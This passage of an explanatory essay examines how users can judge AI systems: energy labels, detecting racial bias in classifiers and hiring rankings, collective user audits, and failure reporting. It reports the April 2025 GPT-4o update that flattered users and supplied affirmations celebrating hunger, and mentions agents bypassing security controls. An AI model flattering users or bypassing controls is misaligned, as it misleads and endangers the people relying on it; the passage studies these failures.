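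Even someone who knows the right figure can't use it to choose a model unless the models' energy use is visible. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, tested the effect of showing it. They asked 365 working people in the UK to choose between two fictional models for a writing task, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. One group saw only the stars. The other also saw an energy label like those on European fridges, which gave the five-star model an F and the three-star model a B.

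The label raised the share of participants who chose the efficient model from 4.7% to 39.3%, about an eightfold increase (odds ratio 12.89). It had a stronger effect on people with stronger environmental attitudes. Even with the label, most participants chose the model labelled F, although the task was low-stakes.

Both models were actually GPT-4o mini. Among people who saw the label, those who chose the "efficient" model were still less satisfied with it (median 5.33, against 6.00 for the other choice) and rated its quality lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. The three-star rating may have caused it more than the energy label did, since it gave people reason to expect worse answers. People also picked their own model, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

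The same people did not write significantly more or longer prompts after choosing the efficient model, as they might have if they felt they had earned the extra use. But the experiment had very little statistical power to detect such a change (0.05 for the number of prompts and 0.12 for their length), so their behaviour may still have changed.

Patkar and colleagues also recruited eleven frequent chatbot users from their own networks to use a prototype for five days. It offered three modes and showed an estimate of energy use with every answer. Participants chose the energy-efficient mode for 155 of 278 prompts. The researchers calculated total use at 165 Wh, 47% less than if every prompt had gone to the most powerful mode.

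The saving is uncertain because the researchers estimated energy from token counts and had no comparison group. Some participants might have chosen a smaller model anyway, and daily questions about energy awareness may have influenced the rest. Prompts did not get shorter. The most powerful mode received fewer than a quarter of the prompts but accounted for about 89% of the estimated energy, and three heavy users accounted for 77%.

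The 165 Wh that eleven people used in five days is also close to Hausfather's estimate for a single Claude Code prompt. A chatbot user who picks the efficient mode all week could cancel out the saving with one request to an agent, and an ordinary interface would not show this.

### Whether a per-query figure helps

Google's figure is useful to someone who worries about asking a chatbot for a recipe, because it shows that the energy used is negligible compared with most household uses. It is less useful for understanding how much AI consumes overall, which Ritchie estimates was about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Hausfather writes that the small numbers given to consumers seem inconsistent with such large totals.

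This is partly because Google reports a median, the middle value when all prompts are ranked by energy use. Suppose 99 of 100 prompts are chat questions that use 0.24 Wh each, and one is an agent request that uses 150 Wh. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the agent request accounts for 86% of the energy.

Ten billion median chat prompts a day would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to United Nations University's *AI's Environmental Cost, Made Visible*. That total includes everything from video streaming to training new models, so multiplying the energy used by one prompt is a poor way to estimate it.

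A fixed figure also can't help users notice waste, because it stays the same whether an agent solves a task directly or keeps repeating steps without progress. To notice waste, users would need a figure from their own session, shown beside the usual consumption for a similar task. Providers have the token counts for this, but converting them into energy would require data that most providers don't disclose. The EU's AI Act provides for some documentation of energy use, but Klesel and Messer found no standard label for users.

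Even if users had good figures on what an AI system consumes, providers would still largely decide how much it uses. A single user who switches models saves very little, while a provider that changes the default affects everyone who keeps it. Most Claude Code users kept the lower reasoning setting when it was the default.

*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* suggests measuring energy per successful task instead of per token. A small model that needs ten attempts can then score worse than a large one that needs only one. But someone has to decide which tasks succeeded. If the gym manager accepts a billing program that ignores refunds, the task counts as a success, and the figure doesn't include the energy needed to repair the program months later.

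## Whether users can recognise implicit bias

If a billing program ignores refunds, the gym manager can eventually find the fault in the gym's accounts. Unequal treatment is harder to find because it is a difference between groups, and most users see only their own results. *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) defines algorithmic bias as an unintended result of machine learning in which a model favours the dominant group in society over a minority. Such bias is implicit if it isn't stated openly in any single output.

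### Why one person's results show so little

Suppose an AI system screens job applications and accepts 60% of applicants from one group but only 45% of equally qualified applicants from another. An applicant from the second group gets a rejection and wonders whether bias was the reason. The system rejects 55% of this group, but it would still reject 40% if it treated both groups alike. If the applicant had thought bias and equal treatment equally likely, the probability of bias is now

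0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.40) = 0.58

so the rejection has raised it only from 50% to 58%. Ten decisions would not settle the matter either. Assuming independent outcomes, someone from the second group would get four acceptances or fewer about half the time, but so would about one in six people whom the system treated fairly.

To detect the gap reliably, someone has to compare many applicants from both groups. The usual standard allows a 5% risk of finding a gap where none exists and requires an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of cases needed in each group is then roughly

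n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. For rates of 60% and 45%, this gives about 170 cases per group, or 340 in total. Smaller gaps need far more cases because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

| Acceptance rates | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | about 40 |
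| 60% and 45% | about 170 |
| 60% and 55% | about 1,530 |

With 20 cases per group, a comparison would detect the gap between 60% and 45% about one time in six. About one time in five, the disadvantaged group would appear to do at least as well as the other group. Users who pool their evidence can get closer to the number of cases needed.

The cases must also be comparable, since one group may have had stronger applicants. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study of hiring by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, treats a system as biased when its behaviour depends on candidates' social identities and not their qualifications. A recruiter who screens hundreds of applications might have enough cases to check this, but would need to record the results for each group and compare similar candidates. A rejected applicant cannot check, because they do not have other candidates' applications or results.

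A chatbot user can at least send the same request twice under different names. But if the answers differ, the name may not be the reason, because a chatbot's answers also vary by chance, as the conflicting emergency advice in the medical experiment showed. The user would have to repeat the request many times under each name to tell whether the name made a difference.

### Bias in one answer and bias across many

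A user who recognises a slur or an ethnic caricature can object to it the first time it appears. Other stereotypes become visible only across many outputs. If someone asks for a picture of a nurse and gets a woman, nothing is wrong with the picture, but a system that almost never draws male nurses is biased, and users can't detect that from one picture.

Science News Explores' *ChatGPT and other AI tools are full of hidden racial biases* describes a study that looked for this less obvious kind of bias in language models. The study compares it to the prejudice of people who claim not to see skin colour but still hold racist beliefs. It builds on experiments from 1933 to 2012, in which people chose five words from a list of 84 to describe racial groups. Other people rated the words from −2 to +2, giving "cruel" −1.81 and "brilliant" 1.86. Averaging such ratings over many descriptions can reveal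 a slight bias that a reader of any one description would miss.

Dialect can also affect how a model treats people. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* uses 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles to examine software that detects emotions in text. It argues that the human labels behind such software often reflect dominant cultural norms, which limits how well the software detects emotion in dialects that training data often omit, such as African American Vernacular English. A person who writes in this dialect sees at most how the software interprets their own messages, not how it would have interpreted the same feeling expressed in standard American English.

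Wilson and colleagues measured bias that appears in rankings rather than in text. They had three language models convert job descriptions and CVs into lists of numbers, then ranked the CVs by how closely they matched each job. The CVs carried names and memberships that suggested the candidate's race. In comparisons of white candidates with Black, Asian or Hispanic ones, white candidates made up between 61% and 83.5% of the top tenth on average, where equal treatment would give 50%. A recruiter using such a ranking would see a list of plausible candidates with nothing to object to. The models were small and built for searching and matching text, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots.

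### What people noticed in the training data

Researchers often trace a model's bias to its training data. If users could see problems in that data, they might be able to predict unequal treatment without collecting hundreds of results. Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested this in three online experiments with 769 people in total, reported in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (*Media Psychology*, 2025). Participants saw a prototype of a system that was supposed to recognise emotions in faces, along with examples of its training images.

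The first experiment used skewed data, in which the happy faces were white and the sad faces were Black. A model trained on such images can learn to use race as a shortcut for emotion. In *PSU study*, Rogers quotes Sundar comparing this to an AI system that is trained mostly on dogs in parks and then classifies any animal on a green background as a dog. The second experiment tested missing groups, for example by showing only white faces in both categories. Race can't serve as a shortcut here, but the model isn't trained on other faces and may misclassify their emotions.

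Viewers also have to spot the two defects in different ways. The skewed set shows both groups, so the viewer has to connect race with emotion, while spotting the defect in the all-white set means thinking of people who aren't shown.

In the third experiment, participants saw happy white and sad Black faces, happy Black and sad white faces, only white faces, only Black faces, or a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that the researchers asked in each experiment whether the system treated every racial group equally, and that most participants noticed no bias. Sundar told Rogers that participants gave little thought to race and believed the system was just doing its job of telling happy faces from unhappy ones.

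Participants may not have noticed the pattern, or may not have understood what it implies. Someone who saw that every happy face was white, but didn't know that a model can learn race as a sign of happiness, would have no reason to expect unequal treatment. Their answers to the question about equal treatment don't show which explanation is correct. The two problems need different remedies, because pointing out the pattern would help only people who already understand why it matters.

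Participants were much more likely to see bias once the system made biased mistakes, such as reading white faces correctly but Black faces wrongly. Chen told Penn State that people then ignored the training data and judged the system by its results. Even so, Sundar said, many dismissed the errors as a one-time failure.

The earlier experiment by Chen and Sundar, with 430 people, shows that four results can be enough to change people's views. One group saw the supposed system classify two white faces correctly and two Black faces wrongly, while another saw it classify all four correctly. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the system's racial bias at 4.07 on average and the second group rated it at 1.70. The first group's average is still close to the middle of the scale, so many participants who saw the system misclassify both Black faces remained unsure.

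Their doubt was reasonable, because a system that makes errors on two of four faces at random will get both Black faces wrong one time in six. Participants who called this prototype biased were right, but people who judge by such small samples will also call some fair systems biased. Chen and Sundar warn that users may form a strong opinion about racial bias after one or two failures.

### Users from the affected group

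Kim, Lee and Oh (2024) observed in *Questioning artificial intelligence* that little was known about how people's social identities affect their perception of biased automated decisions. Most participants in the first two *Media Psychology* experiments were white, so the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants for the third.

Black participants were more likely than white participants to identify racial bias, mainly when Black faces represented the unhappy emotions. According to Penn State, Black participants often recognised bias only in that case. They were therefore more likely to notice a negative portrayal of their own group, which is a narrower ability than spotting unbalanced data in general.

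This may be because people who have met a stereotype before recognise it more easily, or because they have more to lose from it. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and it compared only Black and white Americans looking at faces. It still gives some reason to include the people a system may harm when evaluating it, though they can't be expected to catch everything. They often aren't the system's users, either. A rejected job applicant may never see the software that ranked the CVs, and the recruiter who does see it may belong to the group it favours.

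### What faces can and cannot show about chatbots

The prototype is realistic in one respect. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) notes that real algorithms for recognising facial expressions tend to perform poorly for people of some races and skin colours. They are also less accurate on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones.

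But bias is unusually easy to see in a face classifier. The image shows the person's apparent race, and anyone can compare a broad smile with the label "sad". Participants also saw results for several people side by side. A chatbot user typically sees one conversation, where there may be no obviously correct answer and nothing shows whether a name or dialect influenced the response. Someone who asks for salary negotiation advice can't tell from a reasonable-looking figure whether a person with a different name would have been told to ask for more.

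The finding that people judge by results probably applies to chatbots too, since it concerns how people reason about evidence rather than how faces look. But users may not notice a chatbot's bias as readily as they noticed misread faces. They may also be worse at spotting bias in a chatbot's training data than the experiments suggest, because a few dozen faces fit on a screen, whereas nobody can look over all the text that trained a chatbot.

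### How biased recommendations change decisions

Companies often keep a person in the hiring process partly to correct the software. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. To test whether people would counteract biased recommendations, they recruited participants online in the United States and analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 of them.

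For each decision, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four had similar qualifications, which other people had rated beforehand. The fifth lacked the qualifications and served as an attention check. Anyone who passed over the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other. All the candidates had men's names, and the 16 occupations ranged from usher and housekeeper to nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst.

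Each participant made one decision without AI and then up to three with simulated recommendations. One set of recommendations was neutral, and another had a moderate bias based on the rates from the three language models. The severely biased set recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Some participants saw biases in the opposite direction, so the researchers could test whether people simply preferred recommendations that matched common stereotypes. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

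| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | Estimated chance that participants chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

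Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices closely matched them, with no significant difference. Their choices differed significantly from the recommendations only when the bias was severe, and even then the difference was small. The pattern for low-status jobs was similar, though some of the differences from decisions made without AI or with neutral advice were not statistically significant.

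These figures show that people adopted the bias, but they don't show how many failed to notice it, because participants rated the quality and importance of the recommendations, not their fairness. A single decision was also weak evidence of bias. A fair system that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose both white ones one time in six, and each participant saw at most one severely biased set. The bias became clear only when the researchers combined hundreds of decisions. Since the candidates were about equally good, following the advice may have seemed a harmless way to break a tie. Recruiters might resist more when the better candidate is obvious, but this experiment didn't test that.

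Doubting the system only partly protected participants from its bias. For high-status jobs, participants who considered the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates when the AI strongly favoured non-white ones. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched familiar stereotypes, but by 49.3% when the bias was reversed. People may therefore look for the kinds of discrimination they have heard about and overlook unfamiliar ones.

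Experience didn't noticeably help participants. The researchers predicted participants' choices no better when they took into account previous hiring experience or knowledge of AI in hiring. However, few participants were likely to be professional recruiters, and the study didn't measure training in programming or machine learning.

The experiment also tested an exercise that many employers use in bias training, the implicit association test. People sort words or pictures as quickly as they can, and their reaction times indicate which ideas they associate with each other. This version measured associations between race and social status, and participants took it either before or after choosing candidates.

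Taking the test first seemed to make choices less stereotypical. For high-status jobs, preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The reported effect also concerns which candidates people favoured for which jobs, averaged across all the recommendations, so it doesn't establish that people followed biased advice less closely. Wilson and colleagues suggest that other ways of making people aware of stereotypes might work as well, because test scores didn't predict decisions. They also cite earlier research in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias, so training people to recognise it may be more useful than measuring their own associations.

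### Information meant to reveal bias

Results from a few cases are weak evidence, so a disclosure about the system could in principle help users more than their own experience does. Most experiments on such disclosures measure trust, which can change without people getting better at finding bias.

*Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) gave 27 people descriptions of the training data for four imaginary systems. Ten had no background in computing or engineering, eight had such a background but no machine-learning experience, and nine had machine-learning experience. The descriptions answered questions about how the data was collected, which groups it covered and what problems were known. The descriptions for bail recommendation and facial expression recognition contained warning signs such as small samples and unbalanced demographics, while the data for university admissions and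 speech recognition looked fairly balanced.

Participants rated the systems with warning signs as less fair, with a median of 17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28, compared with 22.5 for the others, and trusted them less. The ratings didn't differ significantly by technical background. Twelve participants said the demographic information gave them a clear picture of possible bias. One beginner said bar charts made it obvious when the data consisted mainly of white people or men.

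Anik and Bunt's study is the most encouraging evidence that a disclosure can help lay users recognise a risk of bias. It seems to conflict with the *Media Psychology* experiments, but participants there had to find a pattern in photographs, whereas Anik and Bunt's participants got charts and an explicit list of problems. The descriptions presented the warning signs together, so the study can't show which of them mattered. It had no comparison group without descriptions, and participants never saw the systems make decisions. They also spent almost eight minutes per system, including the questionnaires, and few people would spend that long before asking a chatbot a question.

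A shorter disclosure might state that the data, or the people who labelled it, were racially diverse. Chen and Sundar, in *Could this be Racially Biased?*, describe an experiment that varied whether the interface showed that the data were diverse, whether it showed that the labellers were diverse, whether it invited feedback, and whether the system's results were biased. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) reports results from 597 people for these four factors. Both diversity cues were associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. The paper attributes this to a rule of thumb that visible diversity is a sign that a system represents everyone.

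The cue changed users' trust but has not been shown to help them detect bias. It could even make bias harder to catch, because Chen and Sundar's 2023 paper cites earlier work in which people who expected fairness trusted a system more even after seeing biased results. Diverse data can also be skewed, as when a set has equal numbers of Black and white faces but every happy face is white.

Accurate labels also do not show whether training data is biased. In Chen and Sundar's 2023 experiment, participants saw a sample of training images in which either all the labels or only half of them were correct. Correct labels made the data seem more credible, which increased trust. But if the happy faces are white and the sad faces are Black, the labels can all be correct even though the data links race to emotion.

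Once the system showed biased results, the credibility of the data no longer raised participants' confidence in the system's competence. It still made them warmer towards the system and more willing to follow its advice. The experiment didn't test whether label quality helped people detect bias, but an earlier study cited in the paper found that users couldn't tell racially unbalanced labelled data from balanced data. Researchers also study trust in newer systems. *Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), for example, is about how bias affects people's willingness to adopt generative AI.

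Another approach is to show users the groups side by side. In *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment*, Tupakula and Shamsuddin (2025) plotted salary data as red and blue dots without labels and asked students and colleagues whether the two groups looked different. Participants needed no knowledge of statistics. This tests detection more directly than asking about trust does. According to the paper, participants often flagged the one comparison out of four in which men's and women's salaries differed significantly.

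The evidence is too weak to show that the method works. The pilot was small, and people saw more differences when asked about differences than when asked about similarity. The significant result had a p-value of 0.036, but with four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. The paper also presents the same numbers once as average salaries and once as a model's prediction errors, so at least one of these must be wrong. Even with better data, a visible gap in salaries would not by itself prove bias, because the groups might differ in other ways. Making such a chart also requires results for both groups, which a single user usually can't collect.

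## What users find together that one user cannot

Detecting a gap between acceptance rates of 60% and 45% takes about 340 results, which is more than one job applicant can collect. A group of 340 applicants could detect it if each recorded an outcome and they compared people with similar qualifications. This would be a user audit, in which ordinary users search for harmful behaviour in a system, alone or together. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 cases in which people noticed a problem during normal use and then investigated it. The cases predate ChatGPT and involve systems such as social media, search engines and rating sites.

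Users can find faults that a company's own tests miss, partly because they use the system in ways its makers didn't plan for. Shen and colleagues cite a team that spent many months checking image-captioning software for gender and racial bias. After release, users found that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

### From an odd picture to an investigation

Twitter used to crop large pictures automatically, using a neural network that predicted where people were most likely to look. In September 2020 a user posted a screenshot of a video call to show that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview cropped out the colleague and showed only the user, who had lighter skin. Shen and colleagues call this stage initiation. The user found the fault by accident, but was already thinking about a similar one in Zoom, which may have made this one easier to notice.

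The user then told others about it, the stage called awareness raising, and posted the same picture with the sides swapped. The preview again showed the lighter-skinned person. This ruled out the simplest explanation, that the software always kept the same side.

In the next stage, hypothesising and testing, other users tried out their own explanations. One put photos of the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the software might favour McConnell's red tie over Obama's blue one, but swapping the ties made no difference. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. An engineering lead at Twitter joined in to explain that the cropping did not use facial recognition.

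The final stage is remediation. Twitter had said it tested the software for bias before using it. After the press reported the users' tests, the company promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give users more control. In 2021 it offered rewards to people who found bias in its systems, although Shen and colleagues note that such schemes depend heavily on participants with technical expertise.

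Swapping the positions and swapping the ties were good tests because each changed only one thing. But both tests used photos of the same two men, and the photos may have differed in other ways, such as brightness. Showing a general preference for lighter skin would take many pairs of similar photos and a record of every result. Nobody kept such a record, and Shen and colleagues found that users in all the cases they studied closely struggled to keep track of each other's findings.

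A full record matters because people are more likely to post a striking result than a dull one. Suppose the software chose between two faces at random, and 1,000 users each tested a picture of one Black and one white person. About 500 would see the white face in the preview. If half of these users posted their result, but only one in ten of the others did, there would be about 250 posts suggesting bias against Black people and 50 suggesting the opposite. About 83% of the posts would then suggest a bias against Black people that did not exist. Users could avoid this without any statistics by agreeing beforehand to post every result.

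Selective posting matters less when a single example is unacceptable. After Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", nobody needed to show that it did this more often to one group than another. By contrast, when the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her name and saw advertisements about arrest records, she had to search for many other names to find out whether the advertisements followed a racial pattern.

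It is unclear how much of this investigative work lay users can do. Many participants in the Twitter case had some technical expertise, though few knew much about algorithms. In nine of their 15 cases, Shen and colleagues describe whoever started the audit as a researcher or someone working in technology. They found their cases through news and social media, so audits that attracted no attention are probably missing. They also describe their stages as untested assumptions.

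### Publicity and proof

Small-business owners with no special knowledge of algorithms began another of these audits on the review site Yelp. As early as 2011, some noticed that positive reviews of their businesses disappeared after they refused to buy advertising. They discussed this on Yelp's forum, where others suggested that Yelp's review filter was hiding reviews from accounts that looked fake, for example because they had few friends and no profile picture. Some users wrote new reviews to see whether they would appear. The dispute led to a lot of publicity and several lawsuits, but the lawsuits failed and nobody proved that the filter was biased against businesses that refused to advertise.

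On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category expected a total of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site calculated 2.5. The site gave them no way to talk to each other, so they warned other travellers in the text of their reviews. A researcher who had noticed the fault while using the site as a customer later confirmed it with a formal audit. The case received little publicity, though Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1.

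The amount of attention a complaint gets is therefore a poor guide to whether it is right. The Booking.com fault was easy to prove because anyone could enter the lowest marks and see the result. Business owners on Yelp couldn't see what would have happened to the same reviews if they had bought advertising.

The attention a fault gets is also a poor guide to how much it matters. In January 2019, more than a year before the McConnell test, a user noticed that Twitter's image preview had cut off the heads of two women but not two men. Hardly anyone joined in, and little changed. Shen and colleagues could not explain why this case attracted so much less interest than the later one, since the users who raised them had similarly large followings.

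Chatbots make collective testing harder in one respect, because their answers appear in a private window. Anyone who posted a picture on Twitter ran the test and published the result at the same time. A chatbot user has to post a screenshot elsewhere, and it may leave out earlier messages that influenced the answer. Someone else who asks the same question may get a different answer by chance, or because their account uses different stored information or a different model.

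### Where people look for harm

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied how 23 everyday users decided where to start looking for harmful behaviour. Participants first searched Google Images for about an hour while thinking aloud. They then kept a diary for 14 days, reporting possible harms that they found by searching or came across by accident, and later discussed some of these cases in groups.

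The diaries produced 160 reports, about seven per person, on subjects including gender, race, age, disability and body type. Participants' own experience of bias strongly influenced where they searched and how they interpreted the results. For instance, someone who has heard that their hair looks unprofessional has a reason to search for "unprofessional hairstyles". In an earlier case that DeVos and colleagues cite, this search returned mostly photos of Black women. The group discussions also helped participants interpret their findings.

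The 160 reports describe potential harms, not confirmed faults. Participants received $5 per report, for up to six reports, and would probably have reported less without payment. If experience guides the search, what a group finds depends on who is in it. DeVos and colleagues tried to recruit a varied group, but twice as many women as men took part, and no volunteer described themselves as very conservative.

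Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, measured what individual auditors overlook. They gave 110 people without auditing expertise written descriptions of AI systems that a government might use, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing. Each participant judged up to three of 13 systems and chose from a list the groups that the system might harm. The researchers compared these choices with their own.

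Overall, 81.5% of participants named at least one relevant group, but on average they found only 51.6% of the relevant groups. The first figure overstates how well they did, because they could name a relevant group by luck. If four groups on a list of twelve were relevant, someone who ticked three at random would pick at least one of them about 75% of the time. The results also depended on the system. Everyone named a relevant group for the housing system, but only 29.6% did for one that evaluated educational content.

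Several people might notice more of the relevant groups than one person would. If each person had a probability p of noticing a relevant group, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of three people noticed it would be 1 − (1 − p)³.

| Relevant group | Noticed by one person | Noticed by at least one of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Race or national origin | at least 86% | over 99% |
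| Gender | 50% | 88% |
| Age | 43% | 81% |
| Parental status | 29% | 64% |

The real gain would probably be smaller, because people tend to overlook the same things. If all three members of a team forget about parents, for example, the team does no better than one person who forgets them. Jackson and colleagues tested people only individually, which they name as a limitation.

Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how risky a mistake by each system would be. Their ratings rose by only 0.14 points for each step on the researchers' own five-point severity scale, or about half a point from the least severe level to the most. Participants' gender, age, income, education and minority status made no significant difference to these ratings.

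This seems to conflict with what DeVos and colleagues found about personal experience. But Jackson and colleagues gave participants a system to judge and a list of groups to consider, while DeVos's participants had to decide for themselves where to look. Experience may matter more for finding a problem than for judging one that someone else has described. Jackson's participants had also watched a video about AI bias, answered two questions about it correctly and seen a worked example, so they were better prepared than most users.

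### Auditing a classifier from 20 ratings

Even a well-chosen group can examine only a small part of what a large system does. Perspective API, a program that scores how toxic a comment is, helps publishers such as the New York Times decide which comments to review or reject. A reader who sees one harmless comment disappear can't tell whether the program makes the same mistake with thousands of others, and would have to rate them by hand to find out.

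Lam, Gordon and colleagues built a tool called IndieLabel that reduces this work to rating about 20 comments (*End-User Audits*, 2022). According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), the user rates each comment from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra examples near the line between toxic and acceptable, where people are most likely to disagree with the program.

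IndieLabel then predicts how the same user would rate a much larger collection of comments. It uses collaborative filtering, the method film sites use to recommend films that people with similar tastes have liked. A toxicity classifier's training data includes ratings by many individuals. If the user's 20 ratings resemble those of certain people in the data, IndieLabel predicts that the user will agree with those people on other comments too. The calculation takes about 30 seconds.

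Next, the user picks a topic, for example by entering a few insults, and the tool shows where Perspective API's scores differ from the ratings predicted for the user. The user reads those comments, selects examples and adds notes explaining what is wrong. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour and produces a report for the developers.

Seventeen people without technical training, each using the tool independently, found the same kinds of problems as earlier expert audits, along with others that had received little attention. Perspective API missed veiled hate that reinforces stigma, and it wrongly flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Participants also found that it flagged too many comments about sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault.

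The tool relies on predictions that can be wrong. If it wrongly predicts that a user would object to a comment, the user can correct the mistake by reading the comment. But if it wrongly predicts that the user would agree with Perspective API, the comment doesn't appear among the disagreements, and the user may never see it. IndieLabel also needs a large set of comments and individual ratings, which users of a commercial chatbot rarely have for that system.

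Participants sometimes disagreed about what counted as a mistake. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer used it to insult someone, while others objected to it in any context. Such differences can be systematic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a randomly chosen comment toxic. Averaging everyone's ratings would hide these differences, so developers have to decide whose judgement the system should follow.

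### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can also discover together that a system has become worse, even when most of them like each answer it gives. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them far too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new signal probably made the problem worse, because users' ratings can favour agreement, as they did in the experiments on sycophantic chatbots.

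Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. In a small user trial, ratings and usage suggested that people liked the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company trusted the users' ratings over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

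After the release, users shared examples of ChatGPT's extravagant praise, and some ran their own tests. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, retells a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. People who read such an exchange online could judge it as outsiders because the model wasn't praising them, which may explain why the public reaction was so different from the ratings.

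OpenAI acted quickly once the complaints had accumulated:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the hidden instructions late that night to reduce it |
| Monday 28 | Began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

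The episode lasted about five days, whereas users of Anthropic's Claude complained for weeks in 2025 before the company found the bugs behind their complaints. The flattery was easier to confirm because it was visible in single answers and affected ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI could also remove it by restoring the earlier model, without first tracing the exact cause. OpenAI doesn't say how much users' public complaints influenced that decision compared with its own monitoring, so we can't tell what complaints alone would have achieved.

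In its first explanation, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the more detailed account that followed on 2 May. In it, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even when users' ratings were good. It also admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little about what had changed.

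### What complaints leave out

Public complaints helped expose the GPT-4o problem, but they are a poor measure of how common different failures are. Mittal and colleagues ranked their 23 categories of agent failure by how often Reddit posts described them, and again by the share of study participants who had experienced them. The two rankings were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

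Bypassed security controls and excessive flattery or apology each made up 1.3% of the failures reported on Reddit, although far more participants had experienced the flattery. Exposure of private information made up 2.5%, although hardly any participants had experienced it. People may see little reason to post about flattery but find a leak of customers' names alarming enough to report.

The correlation is uncertain because, with only 23 categories, the data are compatible with any value from about −0.4 to 0.4. The AI model that labelled the posts also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample. Participants said whether they had ever experienced a failure, while the post counts covered separate incidents. Participants could also report only the failures they had noticed.

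Asking people what has gone wrong misses some kinds of failure. Without examples, participants recalled failures in only 14 of the 23 categories, although at least one participant recognised each category from a written example. Part of this gap arose because the question asked for a single incident. Even if all 23 categories were equally common, the 36 specific failures that participants described would cover only about 18 on average. Forgetting probably explains some of the rest. How often participants recalled a category was also unrelated to how many had experienced it (a correlation of −0.06).

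A reporting form could therefore collect more failures by showing examples of different kinds and asking whether the user has seen them. Mittal and colleagues also suggest letting users flag unexpected behaviour as it happens, before they forget it. A report is more useful if it includes the full exchange, the model's name and the result of a second attempt, because others can then try to reproduce the fault. AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* presents Lam's tool as one way to gather and share such evidence, and calls for many more methods for the public to take part.

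Better reporting forms do not help people who never report anything. Mittal and colleagues looked for Reddit communities about using agents for writing and office work but found only small, largely inactive ones, so most of the posts they studied came from communities about coding or AI. A gym manager with a faulty billing program would be unlikely to post there. People who don't know a system has harmed them, such as applicants rejected after a biased ranking, cannot report the harm at all. Jackson and colleagues report that their recruitment missed people without internet access and people who don't speak English.

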